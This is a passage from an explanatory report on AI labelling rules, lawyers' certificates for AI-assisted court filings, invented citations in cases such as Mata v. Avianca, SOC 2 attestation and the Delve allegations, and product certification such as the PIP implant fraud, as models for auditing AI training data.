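China's measures come with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, for the form of the labels. Platforms must check for the hidden label and describe content as AI-made if they find it, possibly AI-made if only the uploader declares it, and suspected AI-made if they detect other traces. This is more informative than a simple badge because viewers can distinguish a generator's record from a guess.

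In Europe, companies that provide AI generators must mark the generators' output, and people or businesses that use them to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Providers of generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Article 50 exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, so an unmarked picture may still have been edited with AI.

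The European Commission published the first draft of a code of practice for these duties in December 2025. It asked providers to combine signed metadata with a watermark, on the grounds that no single technique is enough. This seems right, given how often platforms lose the metadata and how much detectors vary. The code is voluntary, but Article 50 is binding whether or not a company signs it.

SB 942 covers generators with more than a million monthly users. The hidden mark has to convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law doesn't cover text. Indicator searched for detectors ten days after the duty to offer one took effect. Some of the thirteen companies may fall outside the law, but Indicator found only six detectors, which suggests that compliance was incomplete.

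All of these marking rules depend on developers' cooperation, and a person who wants to deceive people can choose a tool whose developer ignores them. AB 853's rule for platforms could still help honest publishers a great deal, because their credentials would be more likely to reach the viewer. By 2028, when the law's rule for camera makers takes effect, many more photographs may carry signatures. If another camera then has a flaw like Nikon's, its maker will have far more certificates to revoke, and revoking them will protect viewers only if their software checks for revocation.

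## Lawyers' certificates for AI-assisted court filings

Some American judges require lawyers to certify that somebody has checked any text an AI model drafted for a court filing. These judges want a person to vouch for the content itself, whereas Content Credentials can show where a picture came from but not whether what it shows is true.

The first of these orders came in mid-2023, as news spread of *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings.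 The judge also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### Certificates and Rule 11

Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal court in Dallas, issued one of the first orders on AI-assisted filings in May 2023. Lawyers had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade was more concerned about leaks. He required lawyers who used AI to identify the program and the passages it drafted, and to certify that no confidential information had reached anyone unauthorised. Texas Lawbook warned that these differing requirements could cause confusion.

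Lawyers were already certifying their court filings by signing them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers civil cases in federal trial courts, anyone who files a signed document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, their legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel applied this rule to opinions invented by ChatGPT, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

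| Rule | What the filer certifies |
| --- | --- |
| Rule 11 | After a reasonable inquiry, the filer believes that law and evidence support the filing |
| Judge Starr's order | AI drafted nothing, or a human checked its text against reliable sources |
| Judge Vaden's order | Which passages AI drafted, and that no confidential information leaked |
| The Fifth Circuit's proposal | AI drafted nothing, or a human reviewed its text for accuracy and approved it |

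Rule 11 allows for honest mistakes, because a lawyer can make a reasonable inquiry and still get the law wrong. It also gives a filer 21 days to withdraw a document before an opponent can ask the court for sanctions, although a judge can act without waiting. An AI certificate states that a particular check took place, so a lawyer who signs one and then cites several nonexistent cases has almost no innocent explanation. Even without a certificate, a lawyer who cites such cases has very little excuse under Rule 11.

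The orders probably did more good as warnings. In 2023 many lawyers didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, and reading this on a form might have stopped some of them from citing one. Fewer lawyers need that warning now.

### Why the Fifth Circuit dropped its rule

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate for all its filers in November 2023. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) reproduces the wording, which applied to people without lawyers and to "all citations and legal analysis". The court could have struck out a filing or imposed sanctions if the filer didn't comply, according to Haynes Boone's *Strench in Texas Lawbook* (2023).

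eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) reports that most of the lawyers who commented opposed the proposal and argued that existing rules were enough. An article in Texas Lawbook added that the proposal could cause "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the certificate. For example, an opponent might demand to know whether a lawyer's grammar checker counted as generative AI.

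The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal in June 2024, rejecting a special rule "at this time". In its one-paragraph notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that the rules already require them to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" will not excuse misconduct. The court didn't say which comments had persuaded it, but the reminder closely follows the argument that the certificate was redundant. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

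The notice cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B) as the source of the duty to check filings, but Rule 6 is about bankruptcy appeals, so the court presumably meant a different rule. A program that checks only whether a cited rule exists would have missed the error.

Courts still disagree about special rules for AI-assisted filings. Federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, don't plan to issue AI orders but will punish lawyers who cite non-existent cases, according to Baker Botts (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording avoids arguments about which software the filer used.

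### Invented citations on record

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, give some of the earlier totals:

| Date | Cases in the database |
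| --- | --- |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The database counts court decisions from around the world, so *Mata* counts once despite its many fake citations. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so fakes that nobody noticed are missing. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

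The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. But part of it may be due to delays in finding cases. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and 23 November 2026, while the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. Most of the other 254 are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

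Penalties vary widely. In a Maine case from June 2023, the court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer and ordered payment of the other side's legal costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. The signature matters, as it does for financial auditors, because a court can punish the person who signed.

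There seems to be no evidence on whether certificates reduce these errors. Charlotin's database can't show whether they do, because it doesn't count filings without errors and because the drop in 2026 came while several courts were declining to require certificates.

A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether AI orders reduce fake citations. Federal trial courts assign most cases to judges at random, so the researcher could compare the rate of fake citations in briefs filed before judges with and without such an order. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, already has software that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its records.

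### Certifying that a copy is exact

Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 2017, uses a certificate for a much narrower claim. Suppose an examiner copies the contents of a phone for a trial. She computes hashes of the original data and the copy, sees that they match, and certifies this in writing. The court can then accept the copy as authentic without hearing her testify, if the other side has had notice and a fair chance to object.

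If the phone contains a message that reads "I paid him on Friday", the certificate shows that the copy contains the same message. It doesn't show who typed it or whether anyone paid. The court decides those questions from other evidence. This is a good use of a certificate because the examiner certifies only what she can check, and an opposing expert with access to the phone's data can repeat the calculation.

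A neighbouring provision, Rule 902(13), lets a qualified person certify machine-generated records. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules, stresses that this certificate establishes authenticity and "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

The committee is also working on a rule for deepfakes that would limit what either certificate can achieve. Under the draft, a party that claims that AI fabricated an item must first produce evidence. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A matching hash would be little help, since an exact copy of a fake has the same hash as the fake.

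### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 deals with AI output that a party offers as evidence. Courts test an expert's methods for reliability under Rule 702, but that rule doesn't clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition program and present the match without knowing how the program works. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability tests to the output.

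The public could comment on the first version from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters thought it was premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the phrase "machine-generated" covered too much.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence". The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. Its note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represents the relevant population, what records the system keeps, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. If the rule were adopted, a defendant could use it to press for the kind of training evidence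 that developers rarely disclose voluntarily.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 won't pass soon. The evidence committee decided to consult technology experts before seeking comments on the new draft, and its parent committee took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evidence committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

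### Checking an answer claim by claim

A lawyer who has to certify an AI draft needs to know which statements to check and where to look. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single claims and looks for a source for each. For example, it splits "the company reported revenue of $4.2 billion and net income of $0.8 billion" into two claims, one for revenue and one for net income.

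The system finds names and keywords in the question and answer, uses them to search a collection of documents, and ranks the results. It then compares each claim with the top five results. For a financial figure, it also checks the value, the unit and the scale (millions or billions, for example). If a claim appears to have no support, a language model then checks whether the evidence implies it.

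Saxena and colleagues tried this on a group of AI agents giving investment advice and on general questions checked against Wikipedia:

| | Investment advice | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting source among the top five | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims judged supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

Saxena and colleagues call the remaining claims hallucinations, but some of the unsupported Wikipedia claims may be true statements for which the search found the wrong passage. In the investment test, false claims could instead have passed as supported, because the evidence included the agents' own logs. If one agent logged a wrong profit figure, that log could "support" the same figure in the final advice. A language model also judged the claims, and Saxena and colleagues haven't yet compared its decisions with those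 of human reviewers, or the system with its rivals. For now, the results show that claim-by-claim checking is feasible, but not how far a lawyer could rely on it.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, ask whether the sources an answer cites are the ones that affected it. They gave a small language model 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each question, the model received ten passages and could cite two. It answered 53.5% correctly and scored 71.6% for citing the right articles, so it often cited the right sources but still gave a wrong answer.

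To measure a passage's influence, they remove it, run the question again and compare the two answers:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations)

Each change runs from 0 to 1. If the two answers use ten distinct words in total and six appear in both, the first change is 0.4. If the two answers also have the same citations, the passage's influence is 0.32.

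This takes eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi left it out of the full test and present one example. The model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the right two articles. The ten passages fell into four groups:

| | More influential | Less influential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

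A list of citations can therefore omit most of what shaped an answer, but this example is weaker evidence of that than it looks. The average influence was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring passage must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any passage greatly changed the answer, so the test may mostly have measured how unstable the model's wording was.

The distinction is useful for investigating why a system gave an answer. It matters less to a judge, who needs to know whether the cited case supports the argument, regardless of whether the case influenced the model. ProvenAI doesn't check for that support because it compares only source titles.

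### A real case that doesn't support the point

Lawyers can remove fake quotations and still misstate the law. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted in January 2026 to using AI on a brief without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

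A citation can mislead even when the case is real and the quotation is accurate. Suppose a brief argues that lawyers needn't check citations from an AI research tool, and quotes Judge Castel's remark in *Mata v. Avianca* that "there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". But in his next sentence, Castel says that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and he went on to fine the lawyers in that case.

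| Check | Result for this citation |
| --- | --- |
| Looking up the case | Passes, because the case exists |
| Searching the opinion for the quotation | Passes, because the words match |
| Checking whether a later court has overturned the case | Passes |
| Comparing source titles, as ProvenAI does | Passes if *Mata* is on the list of expected sources |
| Comparing the claim with passages, as ProvenanceTrace does | May catch the error |
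| Reading the opinion | Catches the error |

ProvenanceTrace might miss it because the first comparison relies partly on similar wording, and the claim and the quotation are both about using AI tools. The language model then checks only the claims that the first comparison has flagged. A lawyer who wanted more protection could have a model test every claim against the full opinion, then read the relevant pages herself.

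The state rule that UNC Law Library describes might not cover this brief, since the authority it cites exists and the quotation is accurate. Rule 11 would cover it, because that rule requires support for the argument. A certificate must also be true of every citation in the filing, whereas a model can pass China's output test even if it fails on 10% of the questions.

A false certificate is easier to expose in court filings than in most training-data schemes. Court opinions are public, and the opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes in the brief. If the opponent has no lawyer, the judge and the judge's staff may be the only people who read the cited cases.

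## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations: the comparison with financial attestation

A company buying software often asks for an accountant's report because it has no opposing lawyer to challenge the seller's claims. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which covers how a service company looks after its customers' data. Accountants are now extending this kind of report to AI systems. In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that a start-up called Delve had helped produce hundreds of SOC 2 reports with hardly any auditing.

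### How accountants attest

Suppose an AI developer wants an accountant to vouch for its claim that it holds a licence for every dataset it trained on. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The developer's managers put the claim in writing and take responsibility for it. Accountants call this management's assertion.
2. The accountant makes sure there are suitable criteria for judging the claim. Readers need access to them, and two competent accountants should reach similar conclusions when they apply them.
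3. The accountant gathers evidence by reading contracts, asking licensors to confirm them, watching staff at work and redoing calculations.
4. The accountant decides whether any errors are *material*, meaning that they could change the decisions of people who rely on the claim.
5. The accountant signs an opinion.

The second step would already be difficult, because Fairly Trained's criteria for licensed models don't define a "robust process". Accountants, by contrast, have detailed rules on when a sale counts as revenue.

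The value of the signature depends on how much testing came before it:

| Type of work | Testing | What the accountant reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examination | Enough for *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute | An opinion on whether the claim is correct in all material respects |
| Review | Mostly questions and comparisons of figures, for *limited assurance* | Whether anything came up that would require a material change to the claim |
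| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the checks that the client agreed to | What each check found, with no opinion |

"We found nothing wrong" means much less after a review than after an examination. Neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage, so a reader can't compare either level directly with the 95% confidence that a random sample can give.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the SOC 2 criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The company also designs its own controls, which the accountant examines against the criteria.

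A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

A company might have a rule that it must close a departing employee's accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would read the rule and check whether the company had a workable way to follow it. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would take a sample of the employees who left during the period and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. If the company adopted the rule and then ignored it, only the Type 2 tests could reveal this.

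The list matters as much as the sample. If the personnel department left five people off it, no sample drawn from it could include them. A careful auditor compares the list with the payroll, which the company keeps for a different purpose and has its own reasons to keep accurate. Reviewers of training data rarely have a second list like this.

A company can also get a clean SOC 2 report even if its corpus is full of pirated novels. It might encrypt the novels, limit who can open them and back them up every night, and all of these controls would count in its favour. The criteria cover how well a company looks after its systems and data, not whether it had the right to copy the data.

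A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion with a long description attached, not a certification, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The accountant can list several controls that failed and still give a favourable opinion overall. A customer who sees only a badge on a website doesn't learn which controls failed or which months the report covers.

### The allegations against Delve

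Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments. Two former MIT students founded it in 2023, and it raised $32 million in July 2025. The allegations against it appear in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), whose anonymous author claims to work for a Delve customer. The author began investigating after several hundred customers were told by email that a public spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports.

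According to deepdelver, Delve's platform supplied ready-made evidence that customers only had to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, three security incidents for a simulation, and the same ten risks for every customer. Delve also gave each customer a public "trust page" listing the customer's security measures. Deepdelver's company could publish its page before doing any compliance work, and the page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that the company never had.

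The price should have worried the buyer. According to deepdelver, Delve's salespeople started at $15,000 and came down to $6,000, including another security certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, that would be only $30 an hour. deepdelver also admits that the buyer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. On this account, management's own assertions were false before the audit began.

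Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* summarises the accusations about the leaked reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 allegedly used the same text, including the same grammatical mistakes. The auditors' test results and conclusions were allegedly complete before customers submitted any evidence. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the company had had no security incidents, personnel changes or customer departures.

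Accountants use standard language in their opinions, so shared wording isn't suspicious in itself, but shared results are harder to explain. Suppose nine in ten companies really had no change of personnel during the period, which is a high estimate for start-ups. If the companies were independent of each other, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Each report could look plausible to the customer who received it, and only someone who read the reports together would see the pattern.

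The allegation about timing is the most serious, because an auditor who already has the conclusion when the evidence arrives is not auditing. AICPA standards quoted by deepdelver require an accountant to be independent of the client and, in compliance examinations, to look for "both intentional and unintentional material noncompliance". The accountant must therefore consider that the client may be lying, which goes further than Fairly Trained's trust-based review.

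Delve replied that it doesn't issue compliance reports, according to The American Bazaar. It called itself an "automation platform" that collects information and gives auditors access to it. Delve said that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms, and that what the author called fake evidence was only a set of templates.

This reply does not settle the main question, because an auditor could sign a report that Delve had drafted. The defence of templates is reasonable for a security policy, which many companies can share, but much weaker for board minutes, which are supposed to record what happened at a particular meeting.

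According to deepdelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. The author accuses both firms of approving reports without checking them, and of working from India behind American shell companies. The source of the firms' customers matters more than their location, because an auditor that gets a large share of its work through one platform has a strong reason not to fail that platform's customers. Delve described the firms in its network as established and said other platforms used them too.

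Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes speculation that the accuser has ties to a competitor. Such ties would be a reason to treat the accuser's anecdotes with caution, but they wouldn't explain why hundreds of reports shared the same mistakes. Lovable, an AI coding company that Delve had advertised as a customer, confirmed on X that it had used Delve but had switched suppliers in late 2025, before the controversy. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has also left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. Neither departure proves fraud, and Delve disputes the allegations.

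Customers can partly protect themselves. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises them to confirm that the auditor designed its own tests and to ask what the auditor sees and when. It also suggests picking five to ten controls at random and looking for current evidence for each. A company could do this check in an afternoon, and by deepdelver's account it would have exposed the missing penetration test.

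### What a listed company's auditor faces

Auditors of listed companies work under much stricter rules. Congress passed most of them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that its audited accounts had hidden large debts. Managers must report each year on the company's controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

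| | Audit of a US listed company | SOC 2 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why the company has one | The law requires it | Customers ask for it |
| Who hires the auditor | Independent directors | Usually management |
| Who inspects the auditor's work | A public oversight board set up by the Act | Other accountants, through peer review |
| Who can read the result | Anyone | Mainly customers and business partners |
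| What executives risk by lying | Up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report | Mostly contract claims and general fraud law |

Investors can also sue the auditor in some circumstances, and a large audit firm has more to lose from a lawsuit than an obscure firm with few assets.

These safeguards don't stop every audit mill. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the audit firm BF Borgers of failures that affected more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed only the dates. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies. The conduct resembles what deepdelver alleges, and it went on for more than two years even though the firm was subject to inspections. But the SEC could demand the working papers and bar the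 firm, whereas Delve's accuser relied on a leaked spreadsheet.

### Auditing data like money

Alan Davidson of NTIA drew on the reputation of financial audits when he compared AI audits to them. Financial auditing depends on more than honest accountants, because auditors can also test a company's books against records and events that the company doesn't control. Some of those records and events have counterparts in AI training.

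Under double-entry bookkeeping, a developer that pays a publisher $2 million for books records $2 million less in cash and $2 million more in licence costs. Deleting either entry would put the accounts out of balance. If the developer scrapes the same books from a pirate site, no money moves and there is nothing to enter. Double entry also wouldn't reveal a purchase that the bookkeeper left out completely, since the accounts would still balance. Auditors rely on the bank to find such omissions.

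The German payments company Wirecard shows how much a financial audit depends on confirmation from the bank. Wirecard reported €1.9 billion in bank accounts in the Philippines, and its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. In June 2020 the two banks that supposedly held the money said the account documents were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. The banks' answers revealed a problem that years of audit opinions had not, but somebody had to ask the right banks.

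Licensors could play a similar part for data. A publisher knows which books it delivered and what the developer paid, and it would object to any use beyond the contract. Record labels and publishers already use contracts that let them inspect a licensee's accounts for unpaid royalties. An auditor could ask every licensor directly to confirm its deliveries. This would expose invented licences, which Fairly Trained's document review might miss. It wouldn't reveal unlicensed books, because a pirate library is unlikely to confirm what it supplied.

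Undisclosed training data resembles an unrecorded debt, which is one of the harder things for a financial auditor to find. Auditors look for unrecorded debts among the bills a company pays in the weeks after its financial year ends, because creditors eventually ask for payment. An author whose novel was used to train a model without permission won't ask for payment unless they find out.

The developer's spending won't reveal the pirated novels either. A library of 100,000 novels takes up about 54 gigabytes as plain text, which costs a dollar or two a month to store. Logs of downloads and file access would be better evidence than the bills, if the developer kept them and an auditor could be sure nobody had edited them.

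False accounts also tend to cause a company trouble eventually, because invented profits don't pay wages and the company has to keep borrowing or falsifying more figures. Pirated training data creates no such cash shortage. The model works just as well as it would with licensed data, and possibly better, so the problem can stay hidden until someone checks.

Auditors check a warehouse by adding purchases to the opening stock, subtracting sales and comparing the result with what is on the shelves. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses applies similar logic to a model's weights, because each entry in the training record must start from the weights with which the previous one ended. An auditor can also replay a training step, whereas nobody can rerun a year of business to see whether it produces the same profit. A developer that kept these records from the start could offer better evidence about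 its training than most companies can offer about their sales, but few developers are obliged to keep them.

### When a small error matters

Materiality makes a financial audit affordable. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of profit before tax, so the auditor of a company with $200 million in profit might use $10 million. A $50,000 error in an invoice wouldn't normally change the opinion. This works because investors mainly care about totals, and every dollar in a total counts the same.

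Items in a training corpus aren't interchangeable in this way. Anthropic's settlement with authors covered about 480,000 books and paid about $3,000 for each. At 120,000 tokens each, the books would contain about 58 billion tokens, or less than 0.6% of a corpus of 10 trillion. An auditor who applied a 5% threshold to the volume of text would ignore these books, although they cost the company $1.5 billion.

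The SEC's staff warned in 1999 that accountants can't judge whether a misstatement is material by percentage alone, and that a small one may matter if it hides an unlawful transaction. An auditor of training data could likewise treat any pirated book as material. But the auditor would then need to find a single book among billions of documents, and a sample would be very unlikely to include it.

The threshold ought to depend on the claim. For "less than 4% of this corpus is harmful", as in China's standard, an accountant could give reasonable assurance from a random sample. But it's hard to see what evidence would be enough to show that a corpus contains no unlicensed work. An accountant could instead examine the developer's controls, as in a SOC 2 report, and give an opinion on whether staff followed the rules for approving new data. This is useful, but a developer with good controls can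 still take in an unlicensed book that a supplier has labelled as licensed.

Agreed-upon procedures may suit training data better than either kind of assurance. A publisher and a developer could ask an accountant to search the whole corpus for passages from 5,000 named books and report the number of matches, without giving an opinion on the rest of the corpus. The result would look less impressive than a certificate, but the publisher would know exactly which search the accountant had done.

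### Accountants move into AI

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The AIUC-1 certification includes technical tests of AI agents, which testers repeat every quarter.

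Quarterly tests are an improvement on an annual report, since a developer can change the model behind an agent at any time. AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents. An insurer that bears enough of the loss when a certified agent causes damage has a reason to test the agent properly. However, testing an agent's behaviour usually reveals little about which books its model was trained on.

### The White House accord

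President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits:

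1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether models break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
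4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This arrangement of internal controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee resembles the one at listed companies. That may not be a coincidence, because the task force putting the accord into practice is chaired, Stan reports, by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the SEC.

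None of the four layers mentions the sources of training data, licences for it, or ways to trace an output to the model that produced it. The first layer covers monitoring during training, so an auditor might look at the data while investigating how a model learned about chemical weapons, but would have no reason to check whether the developer had paid for that data.

The accord also lacks the detailed criteria, inspections of auditors and penalties for false statements that give an audit opinion its force in the listed-company regime. The companies promise that the audits will give customers and the public confidence, but the results go to the board under the fourth layer, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

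The companies later promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum internal standards are due. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The auditors have no deadline to finish, so some boards could review compliance before they have an auditor's findings.

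Avani Desai's main complaint is that the accord doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified to do the assessments, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

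Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements would probably help her business. The article discloses this, and the gap she describes exists regardless. But the Delve allegations suggest that a definition wouldn't be enough, and that someone outside the arrangement also has to read the auditors' working papers from time to time. SOC 2 auditors already had detailed independence rules, and if deepdelver is right, auditors broke them hundreds of times before a leak exposed the reports.

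### State laws and proposals

New York City has tried to define auditor independence in law. Since July 2023 it has enforced a rule that employers who use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a direct financial interest in the employer or the supplier.

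The definition is good, but the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't cover their tools. Researchers who looked at 391 employers' websites in early 2024 found audit reports from only 18. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it tests the tool's outputs but not its training data.

California nearly required broader audits. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. SB 53, the milder law he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors when they evaluate catastrophic risks, but they can comply without commissioning a full audit. Both measures concerned dangerous capabilities rather than rights in data.

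The signatories of the White House accord accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps", as webindia123 quotes them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry ideas in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that assessors still find it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they want to measure.

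That difficulty is greatest for tests of how a model might behave in future. Checking whether a developer holds a contract for a dataset is much more ordinary work, and accountants already know how to confirm a contract by writing to the supplier. A legislature that wanted outside audits of training data could start by requiring developers to keep a complete list of their datasets and let an auditor contact every supplier on it.

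## Breast implants and the CE mark: the comparison with product-safety certification

Accountants mostly examine what a company says about itself, while product certifiers can also examine what it sells. The European Union based part of its AI Act on product certifiers' methods, and high-risk AI systems will have to carry the CE mark found on toys, kettles and pacemakers. The mark's best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with an undeclared silicone gel for more than seven years. An undeclared ingredient is probably the closest product-safety parallel to undeclared training data.

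### How product certification works

For a product such as an implant, certification and the controls that follow it have six parts:

1. A law or technical standard sets requirements, such as how much force the shell must withstand.
2. A laboratory tests a sample of the design.
3. An assessor audits the maker's quality system, meaning the procedures that are supposed to make every later unit match the sample.
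4. The maker keeps batch records, which link each unit to its materials and production date.
5. After sale, public authorities carry out market surveillance. They investigate complaints and test products that are already in shops or hospitals.
6. If a product turns out to be dangerous, the maker or an authority recalls it, using the batch records to find the affected units.

Testing an implant's strength means bursting it, so a laboratory can test only a sample. Certifiers rely on the quality system to ensure that the result also holds for untested implants. If the factory changes an ingredient, the result no longer applies to the implants it sells.

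The CE mark is the maker's own statement that a product meets the EU laws that require the mark. In ISO/IEC's terms it is a declaration, and for many products nobody outside the company checks that statement before sale. Riskier products also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess them. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

### The PIP fraud

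PIP's notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. PIP started using the unapproved gel in October 2002. The industrial gel was seven times cheaper, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*.

The EU then moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, naming a gel from the American supplier Nusil. TÜV Rheinland certified the design 19 days later, when PIP had already been using a different gel for more than a year.

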